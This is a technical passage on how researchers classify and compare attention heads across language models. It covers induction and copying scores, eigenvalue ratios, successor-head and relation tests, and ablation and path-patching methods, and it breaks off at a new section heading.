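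Sequence length also affects the attention weights of heads that are good at induction. Suppose a head's pre-softmax attention score for the target is 5 higher than its score for every other token. The target then counts for as much as 148 other tokens, since e⁵ is about 148. With 75 other tokens, a typical number for two copies of a 50-token sequence, the target receives a weight of 0.66. With the same score difference but 1,500 other tokens, as for two copies of a 1,000-token sequence, it receives 0.09.

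Very short texts cause the opposite problem, because a head can score high on them by chance. Aoyama and colleagues trained some models that could read only 4, 8 or 16 tokens at once, and shortened the repeated segment to half that length. They simulated random attention and found that, to stand out from chance at the 1% level, a head would need to score 0.72 with a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 with 8 and 0.16 with 16. A score of 0.30 is therefore below the threshold for a context of 8 tokens, though on two copies of a 50-token segment it is about 20 times the score that uniform attention would get.

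### The first token

Many heads put much of their attention on the first token, which often carries no information about the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. COAI Research's *05 induction heads*, a software tutorial, counts 510 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B as first-token heads and only 12 as previous-token heads, using a cut-off of 0.3 for both. However, the tutorial tested only one nine-word sentence, and in a text of ten tokens even uniform attention gives the first token an average of 0.29, just under the cut-off.

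Some researchers ignore the first token and rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to one. If a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the first token, 0.04 to the previous token and 0.01 to all other tokens combined, its previous-token score rises from 0.04 to 0.80. The rescaled score shows how the head distributes the rest of its attention, but no longer reflects that the head mostly attends to the first token.

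A score can include or ignore attention to the first token, but ignoring it can hide part of a head's function. Adler and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the first token from 90–100% of positions. The exact attention weight changes smoothly along the text, and the heads use it to write information about the current position.

The score also depends on which positions are included in the average. In TransformerLens, the default score divides the attention on target positions by the attention from all positions, including the first copy of the segment, where an induction head has no target yet. With a start token and two copies of 50 tokens, a perfect induction head therefore scores 50/101, or about 0.50. If that head attends only to the start token throughout the first copy and the researcher excludes attention to that token, the score rises to 1.

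The start token can also affect how the model behaves. Olsson and colleagues report that without it, some heads that matched prefixes on real text got unusually low scores on the random sequences. They used a start token in the prefix-matching test but mistakenly left it out of the copying test.

### Random text and natural text

One can also compute the prefix-matching score on ordinary text by averaging a head's attention wherever a token has occurred before. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) does this for Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, and calls the result the induction score. Bajaj and colleagues use the same name for a score on repeated lists of tokens, so a reader can't tell from the name alone which text the model received.

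The two versions can give quite different numbers. If "the" has already occurred 20 times in a document, the next "the" has 20 possible targets, and a head that attends only to those targets gives each an average of 0.05 of its attention. Ordinary text also contains the associations between words that random tokens were meant to remove, and scoring on it misses fuzzy induction, where a head matches related tokens instead of identical ones.

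Literal induction is a small part of what attention does on ordinary text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that it accounts for under 2% of the attention in Mistral-7B on prose. The paper also divides the attention on a token by the head's average attention at the same distance, leaving out attention sinks, so a score of 1 means no preference for that token beyond the effect of distance. This correction is useful on natural text, where a head that favours nearby tokens will often hit a nearby target by accident.

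The heads that score high on random text are not always the ones that matter in a particular natural sentence. Adler and colleagues found that head 0.5 in GPT-2 small had the highest duplicate-token score on repeated random sequences, at 0.72. But it is not one of the three duplicate-token heads that Wang and colleagues identified in the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John.

Adler and colleagues also ranked the heads of Gemma-2-2B on web text by how far each head's output departed from what the tokens' average behaviour would predict. The strongest induction head on random text came third out of 208, but the rank correlation between the two measures across all heads was only 0.45. The web-text ranking picks up every kind of context-dependent behaviour, not just induction, so a perfect correlation was unlikely.

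Scores on random sequences can depend on the type of token used. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested SpiritLM, a model that processes both text and speech, on repeated random sequences of text tokens, speech tokens or a mixture. The distribution of scores across heads was similar in all three cases, but the strength of the scores varied. A fixed cut-off may therefore select different heads when the token type changes, even if the ranking of heads stays the same.

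### What to fix when the models differ

A comparison between models should use the same segment length and number of copies for all of them, and the whole text has to fit into the shortest context. Aoyama and colleagues shortened the text only for the models that needed it. This is reasonable for following one model through training, but it makes the scores of different models hard to compare unless one also reports the chance level for each length.

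Drawing token IDs at random from each model's vocabulary gives each model a different text. A better method is to draw from a list of words that every tokenizer treats as one token. Bajaj and colleagues did something similar in a separate recall test, using 500 common English words that were single tokens. The start token, the treatment of the first position and the range over which scores are averaged should also be the same for every model.

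Previous-token scores on natural text are especially sensitive to the tokenizer. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from the second part of a split word to the first, for example from "ability" to "interpret". It does the same for years, which the tokenizer splits into pieces such as "1" and "776". With a tokenizer that split more words, such a head would get a higher previous-token score even if it worked the same way. Scoring only pairs of neighbouring words that are each single tokens in all the models can reduce this problem.

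### Changing the sentences

When a head's target is usually in the same relative position, a researcher can also credit the head with a more complex function than it has. English adjectives usually come right before their nouns, so a head that links the two could just be attending to a neighbouring word. In one of Voita and colleagues' English–Russian models, the best head at finding an adjective's noun was right 82% of the time, while always choosing the most common relative position was right 72% of the time. They called a head syntactic only if it beat this kind of guess by at least 10%.

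Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested the problem more directly by changing the sentences. They looked for heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous noun, such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured how much each head in two Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters, attended from the noun to the word that settles its meaning.

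In the smaller model, the strongest head was 3.2 (layers and heads are both numbered from one here). It gave the modifier an average weight of 0.76, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for the model's heads. During training, 3.2 and its neighbour 3.1 both began attending more to the modifier at about the same time as the model got better at telling the meanings apart. Either head could easily have been mistaken for a disambiguation head.

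Rivière and Trott then ran three checks. First, they subtracted each head's average attention to the preceding token from its attention to the modifier, to see whether the modifier got more attention than a preceding token usually does. Next, in 310 sentences, they put a phrase such as "kind of" or "sort of" between the modifier and the noun. Finally, they used 360 sentences in which a verb or another noun determined the meaning, such as "He swung the bat" or "The pond was drained".

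| Check | Pythia-14M (24 heads) | Pythia-410M (384 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to the modifier than to preceding tokens in general | 3.2 at the end of training; 3.1 only earlier | 11 heads, including 1.11, 1.14, 6.5 and 23.8 |
| Still attends to the modifier after the inserted phrase | 3.1 only | Several heads, including 1.7, 1.14, 6.4 and 24.8 |
| Attends to the clue whether it is a noun or a verb | No head | Several heads, including 1.7, 1.14, 4.7 and 6.10 |

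Head 3.2 passed the first check but failed the second. In "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of", the token just before the noun. It is closer to a previous-token head that gives modifiers some extra weight than to a head that locates the clue. The subtraction alone would not have revealed this, because the head did attend more to modifiers than to other neighbours in the original sentences.

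Head 3.1 kept attending to the modifier across the inserted phrase, but it did not play the same role in the sentences with other kinds of clue. In those sentences, the smaller model used almost entirely separate sets of heads for verbs and nouns, mostly in layer 6. The larger model had heads with a broader role, and 1.14 is the only head that Rivière and Trott name under all three checks. Comparing only the original sentences would have made head 3.2 in the smaller model and head 1.14 in the larger one look like the same type.

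The inserted words can themselves affect attention. Several heads in layers 1, 2 and 4 of the smaller model did not attend to the modifier in the original sentences but attended strongly to the last word of the inserted phrase. Rivière and Trott suggest that these heads may respond to very common words such as "of". Using several phrases, some without common prepositions, would help to separate the effect of distance from the effect of the words.

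## Reading a head's type from its weights

Scores for attention patterns depend on the text the researcher chose. A head's weights are the same for every text, so testing them avoids that choice. Researchers cannot directly compare the raw matrices of two models, but they can multiply each model's matrices out into a table whose rows and columns stand for tokens. These tables can be compared because a token such as "Monday" means the same thing in any model that has it.

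### A table from tokens to tokens

Suppose that a head in the first layer gives all its attention to one token, t. The vector at that position is the token's embedding, which is column t of the embedding matrix W_E. Multiplying it by the head's OV circuit, W_O W_V, and then by the unembedding matrix W_U gives the head's direct contribution to the logits, which is column t of the matrix

M = W_U W_O W_V W_E

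The entry in row s and column t is the amount by which the head raises the logit of s when it attends fully to t. With an attention weight of 0.3, the effect is 0.3 times as large.

As an example, take the toy head that read "the cat sat", with the identity matrix as its OV circuit. Suppose that the model computes each word's logit as the dot product of the residual stream with that word's own embedding. M is then:

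| Change in the logit of | Attending to "the" | Attending to "cat" | Attending to "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| cat | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| sat | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The diagonal shows how attending to each word affects that word's own logit. "The" and "cat" each raise their own logit most, as expected of a copying head, but "sat" raises the logits of all three words equally.

A real vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens or more, so M has at least 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues, who introduced this way of reading a head, therefore looked for a single number to summarise M.

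### The eigenvalue copying ratio

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. An eigenvector of M is a mixture of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. For example, the mixture might consist of plural words that all make one another more likely. A matrix that copies should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and the copying ratio measures how far this is true:

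copying ratio = Σ λ / Σ |λ|

Here λ runs over the eigenvalues of M. The toy matrix has eigenvalues 6, 4 and 0, so its ratio is 10/10 = 1. Reversing the sign of the OV circuit changes the eigenvalues to −6, −4 and 0, and the ratio to −1. Some eigenvalues of heads in actual models are complex, but these come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum.

One can find the eigenvalues of the full matrix, W_U W_O W_V W_E, without building it. If the products AB and BA of two matrices both exist, they have the same nonzero eigenvalues. One can therefore move W_U W_O to the end and use W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 64 by 64 for a typical small head.

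In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues balance on average, so the expected ratio is about zero. Elhage and colleagues saw the same balance in the OV matrices of their model before training. They judged that, after training, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model without MLPs were copying to a significant degree, and the largest entries of the matrices suggested the same. Unlike the logit copying score, the ratio required no sample text.

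*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses the same formula but calls the result the fraction of positive eigenvalues. That fraction is a different quantity, because in the formula a few large eigenvalues can outweigh many small ones. If the eigenvalues are 10, −1, −1 and −1, a quarter of them are positive, but the ratio is 7/13, or 0.54.

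The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal, so the ratio's numerator is the total effect that tokens have on their own logits. This total can be positive even when some tokens lower their own logits, and it excludes tokens' effects on each other's logits.

### Two matrices that mislead the ratio

Elhage and colleagues warned that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits. Two tokens are enough for an example:

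| Change in the logit of | Attending to token 1 | Attending to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Token 2 | −2 | −1 |

The eigenvalues add up to 5 − 1 = 4 and multiply to 5 × (−1) − 4 × (−2) = 3, so they are 1 and 3. The ratio is 4/4 = 1, the highest possible value. But this head promotes token 1 whichever token it attends to. When it attends to token 2, it raises token 1's logit by 4 and lowers token 2's by 1.

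This happens because the eigenvectors, (2, −1) and (1, −1), point in nearly the same direction. Token 2 is the vector (0, 1), which equals the first eigenvector minus twice the second. The matrix triples the first part and leaves the other unchanged, giving (6, −3) − (2, −2) = (4, −1). Each part keeps its direction, but the two no longer cancel as before. If the eigenvectors were at right angles, positive eigenvalues would guarantee that no token lowered its own logit.

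The ratio can also miss a function that a head performs perfectly. For example, if the vocabulary is the seven days of the week, a head might raise the logit of the next day by 1 and change nothing else. No day raises its own logit, so the diagonal of M is all zeros and the eigenvalues sum to zero. The ratio is therefore 0, the value expected from a random matrix.

In this case the eigenvalues themselves would reveal the pattern. They all have size 1 and are spaced evenly around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, because applying the map seven times returns every day to itself. The ratio discards these angles. For a series that ends instead of repeating, such as the letters from A to Z, the eigenvalues are all zero, so they don't reveal the pattern and the ratio is undefined (0/0).

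A high ratio is good evidence that a head copies on average. To find out whether it copies particular tokens, one has to check the diagonal or count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other logit. A head with a ratio near zero could still be a successor head or a head that maps countries to their capitals.

### Two ratios for an induction head

In the earlier example K M P R K M P R, an induction head at the second M has to find the first P before it can copy it. The vector at P contains P's own embedding, x_P. It also contains what the previous-token head wrote there about M, which is W_O′ W_V′ x_M if the primes mark that head's matrices. Leaving out everything else in the residual stream, the induction head's attention score for P is

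x_Mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (x_P + W_O′ W_V′ x_M)

The x_P term compares M with P, which is of little use on random text. The other term compares the current token with the token *before* the one the head might attend to. Adding the embeddings turns this previous-token term into another table from tokens to tokens:

W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_O′ W_V′ W_E

If this table has large positive numbers on its diagonal, the head attends to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The table's eigenvalue ratio and the copying ratio of the head's OV matrix should then both be close to 1.

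Elhage and colleagues plotted the heads of a two-layer model by these two ratios. All the induction heads were in the corner where both ratios are strongly positive. The test was partly circular, because the researchers had first noticed these heads by how strongly they read from the previous-token head. But a strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, so finding only positive ones still supported the mechanism.

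They later found that a software error had affected their diagram of which heads read from which. The corrected diagram still shows the connection to the previous-token head, but it also shows two of the induction heads reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens. For those two heads, the previous-token term is therefore an essential part of the attention calculation but not all of it.

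*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) shows how well this kind of analysis can find heads that attention scores also pick out. Kundu trained three small models with 24 heads each to predict the next character of Python code, English or Japanese in Latin letters. Kundu then removed the embeddings and gave the remaining weights to Claude Opus 5.5, which could do calculations on them but not run the network. Without embeddings, Claude could not build a token-to-token table, so it used the eigenvalues of each head's QK and OV products instead, and measured how strongly each pair of heads was connected.

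In all 15 runs, Claude named the one head in the model that scored above 0.3 for induction on repeated random characters. Every head it named scored higher than every head it left out. In the Python and English models, however, it also named heads that scored only 0.03–0.19, so the weights did not give a clear cutoff for which heads to include.

Claude did less well on previous-token heads. It never named the strongest one in the Python model, a third-layer head with a score of 0.66, because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer. In an earlier test by other researchers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had listed exactly the copying heads that measurements had identified in three similar models. Both experiments used models with about seven million parameters, which have far fewer heads to confuse than larger models.

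### Counting the signs of QK eigenvalues

Researchers sometimes classify heads by counting the positive and negative eigenvalues of the QK circuit's symmetric part, which is the average of the matrix and its transpose. Earlier work on GPT-2 found that 33 of one head's 64 largest eigenvalues were negative, and suggested that this is why the head suppresses its own input.

O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, checked 9,512 heads in 14 models and found an exactly even split between positive and negative eigenvalues in every head. O'Desky also proved that the split follows from how attention heads are built, apart from rare exceptions. In the toy head, the split arises because the QK circuit has a single 1 in the upper right corner. The symmetric part therefore has 0.5 in both the upper right and lower left corners, which gives eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5. Because the split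 comes from the architecture, the near-even split in GPT-2 is not evidence of suppression.

The positive eigenvalues were clearly larger in magnitude than the negative ones in 57% of the heads and clearly smaller in 14%, while the rest were roughly balanced. These proportions depend heavily on the model family. GPT-2 small and Meta's OPT-125M both have 144 heads and vectors of the same width, but the positive eigenvalues were clearly larger in 37% of the heads in GPT-2 small and 79% in OPT-125M. A fixed cut-off on the balance between positive and negative eigenvalues would therefore give very different counts for the two models, even though nothing shows that their heads do different jobs.

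### Successor heads

For successor heads, Gould and colleagues used a direct test of the function instead of a summary of the whole matrix:

1. Take a token from an ordered series, such as "Monday", and look up its embedding.
2. Pass the embedding through the model's first MLP.
3. Multiply the result by the head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix. The whole calculation is W_U W_O W_V MLP₀(W_E), which Gould and colleagues call the effective OV circuit.
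4. Compare the logits of the tokens in the same series. The head passes if "Tuesday" has the highest.
5. Repeat this for every token in the test. The proportion of passes is the successor score, and a head with a score above one half is a successor head.

The test uses eight series: the numbers 1 to 200, the number words "one" to "twenty", the words "first" to "tenth", the days and the months (each in full and abbreviated form), and the letters. The day and month series loop, from Sunday back to Monday and from December back to January, while the others do not.

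The score depends mostly on numbers, which make up 199 of the roughly 290 tokens that have a successor, not counting variants such as the same word with a space in front. A head that got only the numbers right would pass with a score of 0.69, while a head that got everything except the numbers right would fail with 0.31. Step 4 is also lenient, because it ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The head passes on "Monday" even if it raises "coffee" more than "Tuesday".

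Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head scored eight times as high as the next best, so the choice of cut-off hardly matters there. But some models, including GPT-2 Large, had no head that scored above one half, so at that cut-off they have no successor heads.

Because the method uses the first MLP, that MLP could already have computed the successor. Gould and colleagues tested this with a trained readout that estimates the model's prediction directly from an early layer. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, the readout gave the successor less than 1% of the time and often gave a common next word instead, such as "time" after "first". The head is therefore needed to turn the token prepared by the MLP into the next item.

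### Shared features for the last digit

Gould and colleagues also looked for shared features inside these heads by training a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into mostly inactive features, on the output of Pythia-1.4B's first MLP. Numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 13 and 23, usually shared the feature that mattered most for finding their successors. On average, 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit had the same most important feature.

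These "mod-10" features also applied to items other than numbers. A simple classifier trained to read the last digit of numbers gave the right value for 94 of 102 such items, including months and Roman numerals. Removing the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head favour "eighth", as it would for "seventh". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked for 89% of the numbers from 20 to 29 and 53% of the months. They did not work for days and letters, so the features explain only part of what the head does.

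The same last-digit pattern appeared in Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2 medium, without changes to the autoencoder's settings. This is stronger evidence of a shared type than a shared successor score, because the heads also seem to use similar information to reach their answers. But the pattern has been plotted for three models, while the successor scores cover many more.

These results support the weak universality that Gould and colleagues claim, but they do not show that each successor head has an exact counterpart in other models, or even that incrementing is its only function. On random passages from a large text collection, cases of succession accounted for 38% of the Pythia-1.4B head's improvement to the model's predictions, and the head also completed acronyms.

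### Scoring many relations at once

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this approach to any function that can be written as pairs of tokens. Their method, MAPS, starts with a list of pairs such as France–Paris and Egypt–Cairo. For each pair, it looks up the first token in the head's token-to-token matrix and checks whether the second is among the k tokens that the head promotes most. The relation score is the proportion of pairs that pass:

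relation score = (pairs whose target is in the top k) / (all pairs)

If a head ranks the right capital in its top ten for 8 of 32 countries, its score is 0.25. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 0.15. To find heads that suppress a relation, they reverse the sign of the matrix and repeat the test.

This test is stricter than Gould and colleagues' because it ranks the target against the entire vocabulary, but looser because the target only has to be near the top, and only for 15% of the pairs. To check the cut-off, Elhelo and Geva replaced the OV matrices with random ones whose entries had the same mean and spread. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed. In GPT-2 XL, 5 did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. This baseline is imperfect because a real head's OV matrix is the product of two narrow matrices, and the random ones were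 not.

The scores from the weights also agreed fairly well with what the heads did when the model ran. Elhelo and Geva gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked which tokens each head promoted. The correlation between the scores from the weights and those from the prompts was 0.95 for copying names. For giving a word's last letter, it was 0.67 if the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 if it could attend to the whole prompt. The weights show what a head would write after attending to a given token, but the surrounding text can change where the head attends and what information it finds there.

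They tested 20 relations in six models. The number of heads that passed varied widely:

| Model | Copying any word | Copying names | Country to capital | Adjective to comparative | Word to first letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 35 | 71 | 60 | 45 | 4 |
| Phi-2 | 15 | 25 | 17 | 47 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11 | 27 | 26 | 27 | 13 |
| Pythia-12B | 9 | 23 | 31 | 28 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
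| Llama-3.1-70B | 1 | 14 | 26 | 25 | 19 |

Only one of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B passed the MAPS test for copying, while Elhage and colleagues, using the eigenvalue ratio, counted 10 of 12 heads as copying in their one-layer model. Both the models and the criteria are very different. The eigenvalue ratio counts every increase in a token's own logit, while MAPS requires the token to rank first, or in the top three for the Llama models.

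The vocabulary probably also lowers the count. Llama-3.1 has about 130,000 tokens, including many variants of common words. A head that attends to "Hello" might raise "hello", "HELLO" and "Bonjour" above the exact token and fail the test. Elhelo and Geva used a larger k for Llama-3.1 to allow for this, but no single k makes the tests equally hard in every vocabulary.

Elhelo and Geva say that the highest score for a given relation is similar across models, and they see this as support for universality. The scores are closer for some relations than for others. For copying names, the best head scored 0.65 in Pythia-12B, 0.71 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 in Llama-3.1-70B. For mapping countries to capitals, the top scores in the same models were 0.97, 0.49 and 0.87. These results support the claim that many models have at least one head for these relations, but not that the models have similar numbers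 of such heads.

MAPS also found every name mover and negative name mover that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small. It found 25 more heads in that model that copy names or map countries to capitals, counting those that implement the negative version of either relation. The original study traced only one kind of sentence, so these additional heads may be active in other kinds.

The method can also work without a list of relations. Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o the 30 tokens that each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B amplifies most, and the tokens the head maps them to, and asked it to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the heads, including one that maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". Patterns were much rarer in the early layers, where heads may prepare information for later layers instead of promoting output tokens directly.

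MAPS cannot identify a previous-token head, because that type is defined by the position it attends to, which cannot be expressed as pairs of words. MAPS does not examine the QK circuit, so it can classify what a head writes but not where it attends.

### What carries over between models

The tests above solve the problem of coordinates in different ways:

| Quantity | If one rotates the residual stream | Between models with different vocabularies |
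|---|---|---|
| Entries of the QK and OV circuits | Change | Not comparable |
| Eigenvalues of the OV circuit | Stay the same | Comparable as a profile, but they do not show which tokens are involved |
| Copying ratio of the token-to-token matrix | Stays the same | Comparable as a number, but calculated over different tokens |
| Successor and relation scores | Stay the same | Comparable for items that are single tokens in both models |

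Elhelo and Geva kept only pairs in which both words were single tokens, which left 45 country–capital pairs for Llama-3.1 but 32 for Pythia. Llama-2-7B has no single token for "Wednesday", so a test on the days of the week has to leave it out. A comparison of two models should use only the pairs that both tokenizers keep whole. In most of Elhelo and Geva's comparisons, though, scores from single-token items predicted a head's output about equally well for longer names that the tokenizer splits.

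*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gives exact conditions for two attention layers with the same coordinates to produce the same output for every possible input. In standard attention, apart from rare special cases, the layers must have the same number of heads, and each head in one layer must match a different head in the other, with identical QK and OV products. The only ways to change the weights without changing the function are therefore to renumber the heads and to make changes that cancel out inside these products.

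Independently trained layers are almost never identical, so Tran and colleagues turned the result into a distance. For each pair of heads, they add the squared difference between the QK products to the squared difference between the OV products. They then choose the pairing of heads with the smallest total. In six-layer models with four heads per layer, each layer has 24 possible pairings. The researchers ranked these by how well the models still worked after their weights were blended, and the chosen pairing ranked between second and fifth on average.

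This worked because the models were copies that differed only in their first attention layer, which Tran and colleagues had reset and retrained while freezing everything else, so the copies shared residual-stream coordinates. When the researchers retrained entire models on large datasets, the blended models performed badly whichever pairing they tried. This does not prove the heads had no counterparts, because nobody has yet worked out every change that leaves a deep model's function the same.

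### MLPs, normalization, rotary positions and shared keys

The token-to-token matrix is exact only for a first-layer head in a simplified model. Each part the simplification leaves out can change a head's apparent type.

A head in a later layer reads vectors that earlier layers have changed, and no fixed matrix can describe the MLPs in those layers, because an MLP's output is not proportional to its input. Adding the first MLP to the calculation helps in many models, but not all. Elhelo and Geva included it for every model except Llama-3.1-70B, where they got better results without it. A comparison between models should report results with and without the MLP. Otherwise the researcher may pick whichever formula finds more heads in each model.

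**Normalization.** Before each layer reads a vector, the model rescales it to a standard size. Elhage and colleagues show that most of this operation can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights, but not the rescaling factor, which depends on the vector. That factor can distort the eigenvalue ratio. In the two-token example, if normalization made the effect of token 2 three times as strong, its column would change from (4, −1) to (12, −3) and the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.33. The head would still promote token 1 in both cases. Successor and relation scores are safer because they depend only on the order of the logits for each attended token, which rescaling a column does not change.

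**Rotary positions.** Many recent models encode position by rotating the query and key vectors, so a head has a different QK circuit for each distance between two tokens. Suppose a head has only two dimensions, uses identity matrices for its queries and keys, and rotates by one radian per token. The eigenvalue ratio of its QK circuit is then the cosine of the distance, which is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and −0.99 at distance 3. The same head therefore seems to match tokens at distance 0 and avoid them at distance 3. O'Desky used distance 0 for the two rotary models in the study, but a previous-token head has to be judged at distance 1 and an induction head over a wide range of distances.

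Rotary positions also limit how much a head's weights can change without changing what the head computes. In a standard head with 64 dimensions, the invertible matrix that cancels between queries and keys has 4,096 free entries. Tran and colleagues proved that with rotary positions, the only changes allowed are a rotation and a rescaling of each pair of dimensions, which leaves 64 free numbers. Any invertible matrix can still cancel between the value and output matrices.

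**Shared keys and values.** The 32 heads in each layer of Mistral-Small-24B are divided into eight groups, and the heads in a group share one set of key and value matrices. They read the same information from each token and differ only in their queries and in what they write. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group in Llama-3.1 often implement the same relation, or that one promotes what another suppresses. Four successor heads in one group are therefore weaker evidence than four in separate groups, and any count of such heads should include the number of groups they come from.

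A single head may also be too small a unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weights into learned components that can span several heads. Most of the components in the query and key matrices had some weight in every head of their layer. The paper treats this as only weak evidence that heads compute together, since a component can have weight in a head without affecting what the head does. If heads do compute together, a test that examines them one at a time could find no head of a given functional type in a model that still performs the function.

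## Comparing what happens when heads are removed

A head can pass tests of its attention pattern and weights even if the model barely relies on it. To find out what a head contributes, researchers ablate it (remove or replace its output) and measure how the model's behaviour changes. If heads in two models are of the same functional type, ablating them should have similar effects. But the effects also depend on how researchers ablate the heads, how many they ablate at once and how the rest of the model responds.

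### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of reference texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on a different text, usually the same sentence with one crucial detail changed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists optimal ablation, which uses the constant output that least harms the model's predictions.

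Suppose a model reads the sentence about Mary and John, where the correct answer is "Mary". Head A raises the logit of the correct name by 5, whichever name that is. Head B raises the logit of "Mary" by 4 in every sentence. In the reference texts, the answer is "Mary" half the time and "John" the other half. If later layers do not react, removing a head changes the lead of "Mary" over "John" as follows:

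| Method | Removing head A | Removing head B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −5 | −4 |
| Mean ablation | −5 | 0 |
| Resampling from a sentence whose answer is "John" | −10 | 0 |

Head A's average output raises both names by 2.5, so it doesn't change the difference between them. Resampling makes head A favor the wrong name, which doubles the effect. Under zero ablation, head B looks almost as important as head A, although it carries no information about the sentence.

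*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral output. Zero ablation can therefore cause damage that has little to do with the head's function. Mean ablation's weakness is that its result depends on the reference texts. If "Mary" were the answer in all of them, mean ablation would show no effect for head A.

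The researcher also has to decide whether later heads may change where they attend when a head is removed. Full ablation lets them do so. In pattern-preserving ablation, the researcher records every attention pattern in the intact model, then removes the head and makes the other heads use the recorded patterns. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from the two methods. But pattern-preserving ablation would be a poor choice for a previous-token head, because fixing the induction head's attention would hide what the previous-token head contributes to that attention.

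### Path patching

Ordinary ablation measures everything that depends on a head. Path patching isolates one route, for example from a previous-token head (the sender) through an induction head (the receiver) to the model's answer. It needs an original text and an altered one that differs in the detail of interest. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, describe the steps:

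1. Run the model on both texts and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original text again, but give the sender its output from the altered text. Hold the other heads at their original outputs, and record what the receiver computes from its changed input.
3. Run the original text once more with the recorded value in the receiver.
4. Compare the logits with those of the intact model. The difference is the effect of the sender through the receiver.

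Removing a previous-token head and measuring how much of the effect passes through each of two induction heads can show whether they use the same mechanism. The effect should be large through an induction head that relies on the previous-token head and small through one that finds its target by calculating positions.

### Building an ablation signature

The effect on one task is weak evidence of what a head does. An ablation signature records the effects on several tasks, which have to be the same for each model. Models differ in how well they do the tasks, so each effect is a fraction of what the model could lose:

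effect = (intact score − score without the head) / (intact score − score from guessing)

An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model does no better than guessing.

As an example, head P in model 1 and head Q in model 2 both have a prefix-matching score of 0.90, so this attention score cannot tell them apart. Removing them changes the models' accuracy as follows:

| Task (accuracy from guessing) | Model 1 | Without P | Effect | Model 2 | Without Q | Effect |
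|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating random words (0%) | 80% | 40% | 0.50 | 90% | 81% | 0.10 |
| Translating a word in a list (0%) | 60% | 57% | 0.05 | 70% | 35% | 0.50 |
| Choosing between two names (50%) | 90% | 86% | 0.10 | 95% | 86% | 0.20 |

The signatures are (0.50, 0.05, 0.10) for P and (0.10, 0.50, 0.20) for Q. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for signatures with the same proportions, is only 0.34. P mainly supports literal copying and Q mainly supports translation.

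Another head in model 2 might have the signature (0.25, 0.025, 0.05). Its cosine similarity with P is 1, although removing it does half as much damage as removing P. Cosine similarity is therefore suitable for judging whether two heads do the same job, but judging whether they are equally important also requires comparing the sizes of the effects.

Dividing the fall in accuracy by the model's margin over guessing can magnify noise when that margin is small. If a model scores 52% on a task where guessing gives 50%, a fall of one point counts as an effect of 0.50. On tasks that are too easy, accuracy may not show an effect, because a model scoring near 100% can become much less confident without giving more wrong answers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) therefore measures the log probability of the right answer instead of accuracy.

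Llama-2-7B has groups of heads that differ much as P and Q do. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes token induction heads, which copy text literally, from concept induction heads, which copy meanings. Removing the token induction heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense. Removing the concept induction heads destroyed its performance on tasks that depend on meaning. In one such task, the model sees a list of ten French words and the start of an English version, and has to translate the last word.

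Olsson and colleagues used a much longer list of effects in their paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site. They removed one head at a time and recorded how the prediction error changed on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They then compared these changes with those that occurred early in training, when induction heads formed. Removing an induction head tended to undo what the model had learned in that phase. Such a list could also be used to compare heads from two models if the models have the same tokenizer.

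### Removing everything except the supposed function

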